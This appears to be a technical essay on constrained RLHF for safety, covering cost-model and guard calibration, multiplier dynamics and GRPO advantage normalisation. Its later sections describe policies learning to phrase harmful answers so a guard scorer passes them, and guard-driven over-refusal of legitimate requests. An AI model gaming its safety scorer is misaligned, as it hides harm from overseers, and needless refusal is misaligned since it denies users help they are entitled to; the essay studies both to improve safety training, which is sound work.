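A developer can test how well a particular guard ranks unsafe responses by sampling a few hundred pairs of them from the policy and asking people which response in each pair is worse. If the guard's log-odds agree with people only about half the time, the guard gives no useful guidance on which unsafe responses are worse. If crowdworkers make independent mistakes and agree with one another 60.91% of the time, as in BeaverTails, even a scorer that always gave the intended ranking would match a single crowdworker only about 73% of the time. If the guard does badly, the developer could collect more rankings of unsafe pairs and fine-tune the guard on them, keeping the safe/unsafe label terms in the loss so that zero still separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

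## Does the score's average mean what the budget assumes?

Even if a trained cost model's zero separates safe from unsafe responses perfectly, a policy can meet a budget of zero while giving mostly unsafe answers. If six of the policy's ten responses are unsafe and cost +3.5 each, and the other four are safe and cost −6 each, the average is

(6 × 3.5 + 4 × (−6)) / 10 = −0.3

This is within the budget, although 60% of the responses are unsafe.

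### When very safe answers offset unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and show that it happens in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with the Safe RLHF method and the published Beaver reward and cost models. The finished policy had an average cost of −6.92 against a budget of zero, yet about 23% of its responses had costs above zero. They also gave Alpaca-7B a set of prompts on which its average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses had costs above zero. Training with the ordinary constraint did not make that policy any safer.

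Their own method, RePO, counts only the positive part of each cost:

C⁺(y, x) = max(C(y, x), 0)

The four safe responses in the example now count as 0 instead of −6, which raises the average to 2.1. The average can reach zero only if no response scores above zero. Dai and colleagues originally wanted this condition but relaxed it.

RePO also changes the training step by splitting each batch according to the cost score. Safe responses, which score zero or below, train the policy on helpfulness alone, so it gains nothing by making a harmless answer blander. Responses above zero train it on both helpfulness and cost. The weight on the cost grows with the average positive cost until it reaches a fixed cap, and it never falls, so it is not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense.

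| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost at or below zero | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Example answers only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
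| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did best on both safety measures with both models. The positive part is probably not the only reason, because the RePO run on Llama also used a higher learning rate than the Safe RLHF run.

Where zero is set matters even more when only positive costs are counted. If a cost model wrongly scores one in twenty safe responses slightly above zero, the average positive cost stays above zero even when every response is safe. The weight then climbs to its cap, and the cap determines how strongly training favours safety.

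### A guarantee about the score

An average over a limited sample can also fall within the budget by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, protect against this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. The finished policy then answers the prompts they set aside, and they calculate

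upper bound = average cost + t · s / √m

where m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the risk of failure that the developer accepts. If the upper bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ, provided that the sample average is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

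With δ at 0.1, none of 30 runs on Qwen2-1.5B returned a policy over the limit. Thirty runs without a failure are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. In single runs on Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed the last two. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

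The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score and not to harm as people would judge it. The policy from the first example would pass the test. Its costs have a standard deviation of about 4.65, so with 4,000 responses, the number of prompts held back in one of the experiments, the upper bound is

−0.3 + 1.28 × 4.65 / √4,000 ≈ −0.21

The test would correctly confirm that the average cost is below zero, for a policy that gives unsafe answers 60% of the time.

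Zero also means less in this experiment than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on harmlessness rankings. They left out the safety-label terms that fix the position of zero, saying those terms artificially inflate and deflate the scores.

### What is known about the Beaver cost model's level

Results from Peng and colleagues partly indicate whether the Beaver cost model's zero threshold agrees with an outside judge. The cost model rated 90.6% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated only 51.2% safe. However, the two evaluations used mostly different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the cost model's error. The gap was already 20 points for the untrained Alpaca.

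The cost model rated the Safe RLHF policy ten points safer than the SACPO policy, but GPT-4o rated it eight points less safe. The two evaluations used different prompts, and the change might have hurt the Safe RLHF policy more. The cost model may also overrate responses from a policy trained against it.

Pandit and colleagues' test suggests the opposite, since Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 9% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too, but 9% and 91% are very far apart for what should be similar tests. A developer who copies a budget from a paper should therefore first check the cost model's average on responses that people have already labelled.

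A developer can easily reduce part of the averaging problem by turning each cost into a probability with the logistic function σ. The cost of +3.5 becomes 0.97 and −6 becomes 0.002. The average in the first example is then 0.58, close to the true 60%, because a probability can't fall below zero and so a very safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one. But this works only if the probabilities are about right, and the ranking term in the cost model's loss stretches the scores for reasons unrelated to probability. Guard models' scores are usually probabilities from the start, but those probabilities may also be inaccurate.

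### A five per cent budget with an imperfect guard

A scorer's mean bias is its average score minus the true rate of harm on the same responses. Calibration is a stricter standard. About 80% of the responses that a calibrated scorer gives a probability of 0.8 are unsafe, and its other scores match the rate of harm in the same way. A scorer that is calibrated on the policy's responses has no mean bias on them. A scorer with no mean bias can still be miscalibrated, because scores that are too high on some responses can cancel out scores that are too low on others.

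Suppose a developer uses a guard's verdicts as the cost, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and sets a budget of 5%. The guard catches half of all unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If a share h of the responses is unsafe, the guard reports

0.5h + 0.01(1 − h)

This equals 0.05 when h is about 0.082, so the policy can give unsafe answers about 8.2% of the time and still meet the budget.

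The mean bias at that point is −0.032, but it changes as the policy does. When 30% of responses are unsafe, the guard's estimate is 15.7%, about 14 points too low. When 2% are unsafe, its estimate is almost exactly 2%. The bias shrinks even though the guard's error rates stay the same, so a correction measured only at the start of training would be wrong by the end.

Now suppose that the guard flags 6% of safe responses instead of 1%. It then reports

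0.5h + 0.06(1 − h) = 0.06 + 0.44h

which is never below 6%. Even a policy that does no harm at all would stay over budget, and the multiplier would keep rising. The only way for the policy to get under 5% is to change its safe answers so that fewer of them cause false alarms. It might leave the names of chemicals out of advice on cleaning a swimming pool, or decline to answer. The result would be over-refusal, caused entirely by the guard's errors.

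### How well guard models are calibrated

Most studies of guards measure expected calibration error (ECE). They group verdicts by the guard's confidence in them, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of responses in group b and N is the total. An ECE of zero is perfect.

ECE has no sign, so it can't show whether a budget would be too loose or too strict. Suppose a guard labels 50 responses unsafe and 50 safe, all with 90% confidence, and gets 20 of the 100 wrong. Its ECE is 0.10 whichever labels are wrong, and its average probability of "unsafe" is 0.50. If ten of the mistakes are in each group, 50 responses are actually unsafe and the mean bias is zero. If all 20 are unsafe responses labeled safe, 70 are unsafe and the bias is −0.20. If all 20 are false alarms, 30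 are unsafe and the bias is +0.20. A high ECE suggests that a budget may be wrong, but measuring the size and direction of the bias requires labels on the policy's own responses.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards on twelve test sets, four of which contained responses. On responses, the original Llama Guard averaged 22.7%, Llama Guard 3 averaged 24.0% and WildGuard averaged 18.8%. MD-Judge had the lowest average, at 11.4%. Llama Guard 3 did worst on BeaverTails, at 32.3%. The guards were usually overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

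The error also depended on which model wrote the responses. On answers to jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for Qwen and 37.3% for Koala, an older chatbot. Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% for Llama 2 to 49.4% for Solar. Splitting one test set among ten models leaves fewer responses for each, so some of this variation is probably noise. The variation is still a concern for constrained training, because the policy is a new source of responses and changes during the run.

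Liu and colleagues also replaced responses with a single blank space, which is harmless. Llama Guard 3 gave these blanks an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. A guard like this adds a cost for the user's request that the policy can't remove by answering better, so a batch with a larger share of unsafe prompts would have a higher average cost. In *Safety Reconstructed*, a related test changed WildGuard's verdict in about 30% of cases.

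Newer measurements are mixed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails after training it to be more robust to changes in wording. Two simple versions of the training left the 8-billion-parameter guard with ECEs of 0.23 and 0.25. The paper's preferred version reduced the Llama guards' error by 35–40%, but the remaining error is still large.

*Safety Reconstructed* measured an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe responses above safe ones, despite its higher calibration error. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text, then computes a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. That assumption may suit a balanced test set. But if 5% of a policy's responses are unsafe, a text that both labels explain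 equally well should get a 0.05 probability of being unsafe, and LLaDA-Guard would give it 0.5.

How a guard produces its verdict also affects its scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares guards for images and text, including one that gives only a label and one that reasons before its verdict. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%. The reasoning guard gave scores at zero or one 99.8% of the time, so using its probability as the cost would be almost the same as using its label. A developer could correct the average of such scores but could not recover a finer ranking from them.

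The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the guard's logits by a single number T, chosen on labelled examples. It reduced the label-only guard's ECE to 1.5%. Temperature scaling helped much less when Liu and colleagues chose T on one test set and applied it to the others. Llama Guard 3's ECE on responses fell from 24.0% to 22.0%, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

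Temperature scaling can increase the bias in the mean. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses are unsafe, and a guard gives every unsafe response a probability of 0.98 and every safe one 0.02. The average is 0.068. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.875 and 0.125, and the average rises to about 0.16. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which raises the average when most responses are safe. If the cost is the guard's label instead, temperature scaling doesn't change it, because no score crosses 0.5.

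### Three states of the multiplier

Han worked out what mean bias does to constrained training and tested the result. After each step, the multiplier changes by

λ ← λ + η(ĝ − ε)

where ĝ is a moving average of the rate that the scorer reports, ε is the budget, and η, the size of the step, is 0.5. The multiplier can't go below 0 or above a cap of 10. The reported rate is the true rate h plus the mean bias b, so λ can come to rest in only three ways:

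- It settles between 0 and the cap, where the reported rate equals the budget and the true rate is ε − b.
- It stays at 0, because the reported rate is within the budget without any penalty.
- It stays at the cap, because no penalty that the cap allows brings the reported rate down to the budget.

In the invented case with a 5% budget, the policy settled at 8.2% because b was −0.032. The guard that flags 6% of safe responses would drive λ to the cap.

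Han's main scorer, the untrained general model described earlier, had the second problem with refusals. On legitimate requests, its average refusal probability was 0.18 when the labelled rate was 0.02, a bias of +0.16. With that bias, the policy would have needed a refusal rate of −6% to meet the refusal budget of 0.10. The refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 in every run, pushing the policy to refuse less even though it hardly ever refused. Harmful requests often call for a refusal, so this pressure made the harm budget harder to meet.

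Han corrected the scores with an isotonic map, a step function that replaces each score with the rate of refusal or harm among labelled responses with similar scores, and never reverses their order. About 200 labels for each question reduced the bias to about 0.01. The refusal multiplier then stayed at zero, and the harm multiplier settled near 1.9. Held-out harm was 4.8% with the corrected scores and 7.6% with the raw scores. On HADES, a test that hides harmful intent in images and was not used in training, harm was 28.9% without a budget, 23.6% with the raw scores, and 12.8% with the corrected scores.

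Simpler repairs worked less well. In single runs with a different form of GRPO, correcting both scores gave 7.1% harm, compared with 9.0% when the refusal budget was dropped and 9.5% when it was raised to 0.26 to offset the bias. The harm score also needed correction because it understated harm by 0.24 early in training.

Another experiment changed the level of the scores without changing how they ranked responses. Its scorer was Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI built to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Han raised each probability p to the power 0.3, which turns 0.02 into 0.31, or to the power 3, which turns 0.5 into 0.125. Han used the changed scores only in the penalty and the multiplier update.

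| Scores in the constraint | Average harm score | Final harm multiplier (one run) | Held-out harm (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated, p^0.3 | 0.46 | 10.0 (cap) | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 0.16 | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| Isotonic map | 0.25 | 1.84 | 5.8% |
| Deflated, p³ | 0.05 | 0.00 | 12.2% |

In every run, all three states appeared as predicted. The deflated scores switched the constraint off, and the policy was no safer than one trained without a budget. The inflated scores gave a reasonable result, but only because a multiplier of 10 happened to suit this policy. Changing the budget would have made no difference.

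With Jev's unchanged scores, tighter budgets did produce safer policies. In single runs, budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% gave held-out harm of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. As these figures show, though, a budget doesn't predict the rate of harm in use. It applies to the training prompts, which Han chose because the starting model sometimes failed on them. On the held-out prompts, standard GRPO's harm rate was already under 10% without any budget. Correcting the scorer makes the budget accurate for one set of prompts, but a different mix of users would still produce a different rate.

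### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

Even a correct multiplier has no effect if the optimiser removes it. GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt by turning their rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

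In Han's setup, the reward for a response to a harmful request is 1 − p, where p is its harm score, and the constraint subtracts a further λp. The total is 1 − (1 + λ)p. Take two responses with harm scores of 0.1 and 0.5:

- With λ = 0, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7 and their standard deviation 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1.
- With λ = 3, the rewards are 0.6 and −1. Their average is −0.2 and their standard deviation 0.8, so the advantages are again +1 and −1.

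The multiplier made the differences four times larger, and the division by the standard deviation made them four times smaller again.

The cancellation is complete here because the reward and the penalty depend on the same score. If the reward measures helpfulness separately, λ still has some effect, but standardisation distorts it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) recommends standardising the reward and the cost separately within each group before combining them using λ. Suppose helpfulness rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 2, costs have one of 0.1, and λ = 2. Combining the raw values and then standardising gives the cost a tenth of the reward's influence. Standardising each before combining them gives the cost twice the reward's influence, which is the intended ratio.

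Han compared this with standard GRPO and with a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation at all. The table shows held-out harm, averaged over three runs:

| How GRPO computes advantages | No budget | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine scores, then standardise | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Standardise each score, then combine | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Combine without dividing | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

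In standard GRPO, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the policy safer. To a developer who watched only the multiplier, the constraint would have looked strongly enforced. The version without division had a worse starting point but kept the policy closer to its original behaviour, so neither repair is clearly better in every respect.

### How far these results carry

Han's policy had only two billion parameters, and training lasted 80 steps with eight prompts per step. Neither scorer was a conventional guard model. The formula for the three states doesn't depend on the kind of scorer, so it should also hold for guards and trained cost models, but the benefit of correction could be larger or smaller.

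The evaluation was also not fully independent, because the judge that measured held-out harm had supplied the labels for the isotonic map, although it never scored responses during training. Han checked whether this mattered by fitting another map to a different model's labels. With the undivided form of GRPO, harm was 6.6% using that map and 6.1% using the original. One human annotator also labelled 200 responses and agreed well with the judge. Based on the annotator's labels, estimated harm was 13.6% for a policy trained on raw scores and 8.2% for one trained on corrected scores, so the difference probably isn't just an artefact of the judge.

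Instructing the starting model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of legitimate requests that looked risky. When it was trained with corrected scores instead, it refused 4.0% of them. On a larger policy that already met its budget, the corrected constraint stayed inactive, while the raw constraint raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

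### Correcting either kind of cost

The same procedure works for a trained cost model and a guard:

1. Define the event that the budget limits, such as "the response gives real help with a harmful request", and write rules for labelling it.
2. Train the policy briefly without the constraint, and save responses from the beginning, middle and end. Responses from the starting model alone would miss the later changes in bias.
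3. Have people, or a judge that they have checked, label a random sample of these responses.
4. Score the same responses. For a guard, subtract the labelled rate from its average score to get the mean bias. A trained cost model's raw average is not a rate, so convert its costs to probabilities first.
5. Subtract the bias from the budget. If the result is below any rate that the policy could reach, the multiplier will go to its cap. If it is above the policy's current rate, the multiplier will stay at zero.
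6. Fit an increasing map from scores to labelled rates on half of the sample, and check it on the other half.
7. Use the corrected score in the multiplier update and the penalty. If the reward also contains a harm score, leave that one uncorrected.
8. Label new responses during the constrained run, and fit the map again if the bias has changed.

The reward is left uncorrected because an isotonic map has flat steps, which give different responses the same score. In single runs, harm was 7.0% when Han also used the map in the reward and 5.7% otherwise. In Safe RLHF, the reward contains no harm score, so only the penalty ranks responses by harm. A smooth map that always rises would preserve that ranking better than one with flat steps.

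For a trained cost model, the labels might give a map like this invented one:

| Cost | Labelled responses | Unsafe | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −4 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| −4 to 0 | 50 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 3 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Above 3 | 20 | 17 | 0.85 |

With corrected costs, the policy with six responses at +3.5 and four at −6 would have an average cost of 0.51 instead of −0.3, far over a 5% budget. A guard needs the same table, with the guard's probabilities in the first column. If the guard gives only labels, the table has two rows, and the corrected cost of an unflagged response is the share of unflagged responses that are unsafe. For the guard in the invented case, that share is about 4% when 8.2% of all responses are unsafe. The share falls as the policy becomes safer, so an old table would overstate the remaining harm.

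Two hundred labels may be too few when harm is rare. At a true rate of 5%, a random sample of 200 contains about ten unsafe responses, and the estimated rate could easily be three percentage points too high or too low. Getting within one point would take about 1,800 labels. Han's harmful prompts were difficult enough that about a fifth of the labelled responses were harmful, which made the harm score easier to correct. A developer with a safer policy can label a larger share of the high-scoring responses, where most of the harm should be, and give each of those labels less weight to correct for the oversampling.

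Correcting a classifier's scores improves their average but doesn't guarantee that the average is accurate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that temperature scaling and isotonic maps don't guarantee a classifier's false-positive rate for a limited sample. It recommends conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples and guarantees the rate if later examples come from the same source. Constrained training breaks that condition because it changes the policy that produces the examples.

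Once training ends and the policy is fixed, a developer can run a final test like the one Chittepu and colleagues propose, but with people's labels in place of the cost model's scores. If people judge 35 of 1,000 new responses unsafe, the observed rate is 3.5%, and the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 4.2%. That would support a claim that the policy meets a 5% limit on responses those people would judge unsafe, for prompts like the ones in the test.

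## What policies have learned to exploit under each kind of cost

A scorer can have the right average and still misjudge individual responses, and training pushes a policy towards whichever mistakes lower its cost. If a user asks how to break into a house, the policy might learn to present the instructions in a form that the scorer wrongly labels safe. It might also learn to decline every question about locks, including one from someone who has lost her own key. The scorer is right to label these refusals safe, because they contain nothing harmful, but they reduce helpfulness, which the cost doesn't measure.

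A budget makes the first problem worse. Suppose the budget is 5%, and 5% of responses are harmful, all of which the scorer flags. The policy then learns to rephrase some of them, so that harmful answers making up 3% of all responses pass as safe. The flagged rate falls to 2%, which lowers the Lagrange multiplier. With less weight on the cost, the policy produces more openly harmful answers until the flagged rate returns to 5%, bringing the true rate to 8%. A fixed weight on the cost would have kept up the pressure against openly harmful answers.

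A cost budget limits how much the policy gains from refusing. Once the average cost is within the budget, the multiplier on the cost falls and the policy gains little from refusing more, unless the scorer wrongly flags enough responses to keep the measured cost above the budget. There is no such limit when a guard's verdict is used as the reward, as it was in the most informative experiment on exploiting a guard.

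### Training Qwen3-4B on a guard's verdicts

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The team used group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. The prompts were all harmful requests from the public WildJailbreak training set, some plain and some disguised as jailbreaks.

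The original model wrote eight responses to each prompt. The team dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, since the policy would have learned nothing from them. This left 13,700 training samples for the thinking mode and 6,700 for the non-thinking mode.

The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A "controversial" verdict counted as not safe. The hybrid reward also used a helpfulness score h from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

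- if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe, the reward was the lower of −10 and h
- if the answer was a refusal, it was the lower of −5 and h
- otherwise it was h

Under the guard-only reward, a refusal earns as much as the best safe answer, and it is a much surer way to get a safe verdict. The hybrid reward reverses this incentive. Suppose an answer that passes the guard has a helpfulness score of 2 (an invented figure), and the guard flags a proportion q of such attempts. The expected reward for attempting an answer is then

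2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q

which beats the −5 for a refusal as long as q is below about 0.58. So the policy can gain by attempting an answer even if the guard will flag it more often than not. Because every training prompt was harmful, the penalty for refusing applied only to refusals of harmful requests.

The team tested the policies on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, using WildGuard and a large general model, Qwen3-235B, to judge safety, and WildGuard to detect refusals. They deliberately didn't use Qwen3Guard for scoring. The last column of the table gives win rates on Arena-Hard-v2, a general chat benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

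| | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking: original model | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking: original model | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

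With the guard-only reward, the policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything in the test, but it didn't learn to refuse all requests. In non-thinking mode, its score on the AIME25 mathematics competition went from 19.1% to 19.5%, and its Arena-Hard win rate fell by only one point. The policy seems to have learned to refuse requests that resemble its training prompts, so it is important to know how it treats legitimate requests that also resemble them.

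### Which requests the policy refused

The evaluation set contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The report doesn't specify which of these prompts the refusal rate covers, so the rate may include refusals of harmful requests, which are not a fault.

A refusal rate of 5.3% cannot come from one response to each of the 210 benign prompts, because 11 refusals would give 5.2% and 12 would give 5.7%. The rates of 96.6% and 6.5% are impossible for the same reason. Unless the team sampled several responses to each prompt, the refusal rate must cover the harmful prompts, either alone or together with the benign ones.

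If the 96.6% refusal rate covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal, and many developers would be happy with it. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the policy refused about 2,135 of them. At most 2,000 of those were harmful, so the policy refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts, or 64%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives at least half. The experiment is therefore consistent with severe over-refusal but doesn't establish it.

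If the hybrid policy's 5.3% refusal rate covers all the prompts, it refused about 117 of them, so at least 94% of the harmful requests got something other than a refusal. The share is nearly the same if the rate covers only harmful prompts. WildGuard still rated 98.1% of the responses safe, so most of the safe responses to harmful requests must have been answers of some kind, such as general information or a suggestion of something legal to do instead. Such an answer can be better than a refusal, but it can also be evasive and unhelpful, or contain harmful advice that a guard doesn't recognise. A safety rate doesn't distinguish useful answers from evasive ones.

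### The gap between the two judges

Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the hybrid policy's non-thinking responses unsafe, while WildGuard rated only 1.9% unsafe. The policy may have learned to satisfy guard models without becoming as safe as their ratings indicated, but this gap alone doesn't prove it.

But the gap between the two judges narrowed during training, from 17.2 points to 11.6. In thinking mode it went from 15.2 to 14.0. The judges already applied different standards to the original model, which had never been trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, so the remaining gap doesn't prove hacking.

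The same figures imply that, of the non-thinking responses Qwen3-235B labelled unsafe, WildGuard passed at least a third before training and at least 86% afterwards. Hacking would produce that rise, but so would training without hacking. Training against a guard reduces the harmful answers that the guard detects, so most of the harmful answers that remain are ones it misses.

Determining whether the policy exploited Qwen3Guard would require both the guard's verdicts and human labels for the test responses. If the policy had exploited the guard, it would give more harmful answers that Qwen3Guard passed than the original model did. Qwen3-235B's independence from the guard is also doubtful, because another version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. If the two models miss the same harmful responses, the real rate of harm could be higher than 13.5%.

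The experiment shows that a guard's verdict needs a strong opposing incentive. In constrained RLHF, the helpfulness reward provides one. But the experiment's hybrid reward also penalised refusals directly, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary helpfulness reward would have been enough.

### Caution in policies trained with a cost model

No one seems to have run an equally clear experiment on a trained cost model. Dai and colleagues warn against over-optimising for harmlessness, which happened at their highest fixed weights, but they report no refusal rate on benign prompts. They do print a handful of responses to red-team prompts, with an earlier Beaver policy's answer beside Beaver-v3's.

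When asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed keeping standards up through selection, saving resources for those who need them most, and reducing overcrowding. Beaver-v3 refused on the grounds that the idea went against every principle of fair education. The researchers count Beaver-v2's answer as a successful attack, but a student preparing for a debate might well ask the same question, and Beaver-v3's refusal would be less useful to her.

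When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v3 declined to answer, made a doubtful claim about the law on weapons used in crimes, and suggested contacting the police, the Department of Justice and a crisis centre. Little of this answers any question the user might have had. The annotation guide tells annotators to rank such refusals above bare ones, so a cost model trained on their rankings should give a lower cost to refusals that include a lecture. If so, the policy learned what annotators were told to prefer, even though a user could find the result tiresome.

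Four of the five printed Beaver-v3 responses begin with "I cannot". The prompts were all attacks selected by researchers, so the responses don't show how often the policy refuses ordinary requests. Beaver-v3's helpfulness ratings also rose a great deal, which would be unlikely if it had refused most of the evaluation prompts.

Evidence of harmful text that a cost model wrongly passed is just as thin. The nearest example is Beaver-v1's half-refusals, but Dai and colleagues don't give the cost model's scores for them, so it isn't clear whether that model passed them. The wide gap that Peng and colleagues found between a cost model and GPT-4o isn't clear evidence either, because the two mostly scored different prompts.

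Retraining the cost model in each round should limit exploitation, and Beaver-v3 refused outright where Beaver-v1 had only partly refused. But no run kept the first cost model for comparison, so it is unknown how much of this change came from retraining.

Dai and colleagues released the data from all three rounds, so a researcher could easily test whether the first round's cost model was out of date by the third. The researcher would fit a cost model to the first round's labels, score the labelled responses from the third round with it, and count the unsafe ones it passes. If the third round's own cost model passes far fewer, the older model was out of date. Showing that a policy would have exploited the older model takes more work, because someone would have to train a policy against it for all three rounds.

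### Overcautious answers under a single reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists overcautious responses and excessive repetition among the common signs of reward hacking. Each of its reward models was a single network trained on rankings from both halves of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and PPO maximised that network's score with no cost model, budget or multiplier. Because one score covers both helpfulness and harm, a policy can learn that caution scores well and extend it to requests that don't need it. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness separately, which should make this less likely.

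The paper is still useful for constrained training because it offers a way to notice hacking while it happens. Miao and colleagues changed the reward model so that it first compresses each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, S, and then computes the reward from S alone. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the original text, Y is the human ranking, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever helps to predict the ranking. The second removes other details of the text, such as its length, which might otherwise become something for the policy to exploit. (This β is unrelated to the price of KL divergence.)

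The researchers then fed the reward model responses from the starting model and recorded the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of S, which describes how its numbers vary together. For a new response with representation s, they calculated the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

D is an ordinary distance adjusted for how much the starting model's responses normally vary in each direction. In tests with four language models, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were much further from μ than other responses. If S is roughly normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so a researcher can set a threshold that flags about 1% of the starting model's responses. If the share flagged climbs steeply during training, somebody should read the flagged responses.

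Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance D from the reward to discourage unusual responses. But even an ordinary KL penalty, which Safe RLHF includes, removed much of the damage on safety prompts. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with the new reward model, without the distance penalty, won 69.7% of comparisons against a policy trained with a standard reward model and lost 5.9%. When the standard policy was trained with a KL penalty, the new policy won only 29.7% and lost 37.8%. The KL penalty helped less on helpfulness, where the new policy still won 62.1% and lost 14.7%. GPT-4 judged all the comparisons.

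A developer could probably build a cost model with the same kind of compressed representation. The distance would need careful interpretation, because an unusual response isn't always bad. If the starting model almost never refuses, as with Alpaca-7B, a good refusal could look unusual. The pattern didn't appear in a standard reward model, so a developer couldn't apply the method to an existing cost model or guard without retraining it.

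### Why the training scorer can't reveal the problem

Suppose 30% of a policy's responses are unsafe and the scorer catches 90% of them. Ignoring false alarms, it flags 27% of all responses. After training, it flags 2%. This could mean that the policy now gives unsafe responses 2.2% of the time and the scorer still catches 90% of them. It could equally mean that the policy gives unsafe responses 10% of the time and has learned to phrase them so that the scorer catches only 20%. The scorer's average, and any graph of it, would look the same in both cases.

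Many papers nevertheless report safety with the scorer they trained against, or with a close relative of it.

| Work | Scorer used in training or selection | Scorer used to report safety | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A new cost model each round | A cost model trained on labels from all three rounds | GPT-4 and crowdworkers |
| Chittepu and colleagues | A cost model trained on rankings | The same model | GPT-4 comparisons |
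| *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* | A cost model trained on BeaverTails rankings | The Beaver unified cost model | Ratings by GPT-4o-mini |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Qwen3Guard, in the reward | Qwen3Guard, for the training curves only | WildGuard and Qwen3-235B |

Dai and colleagues checked their unified cost model against human judgment fairly well. It placed about half of Alpaca-7B's responses on each side of zero, and crowdworkers also judged about half of them harmful, so the two roughly agreed on the starting model. That agreement might not hold after training, but the group also had people label the finished policy's responses. Those people were the group's own annotators.

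Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model for the constraint, the final safety test and most of the results. That model rated at least 97% of their policies' responses safe. GPT-4 also preferred their policies to Safe RLHF's, but that comparison is relative, so it can't confirm the 97% figure.

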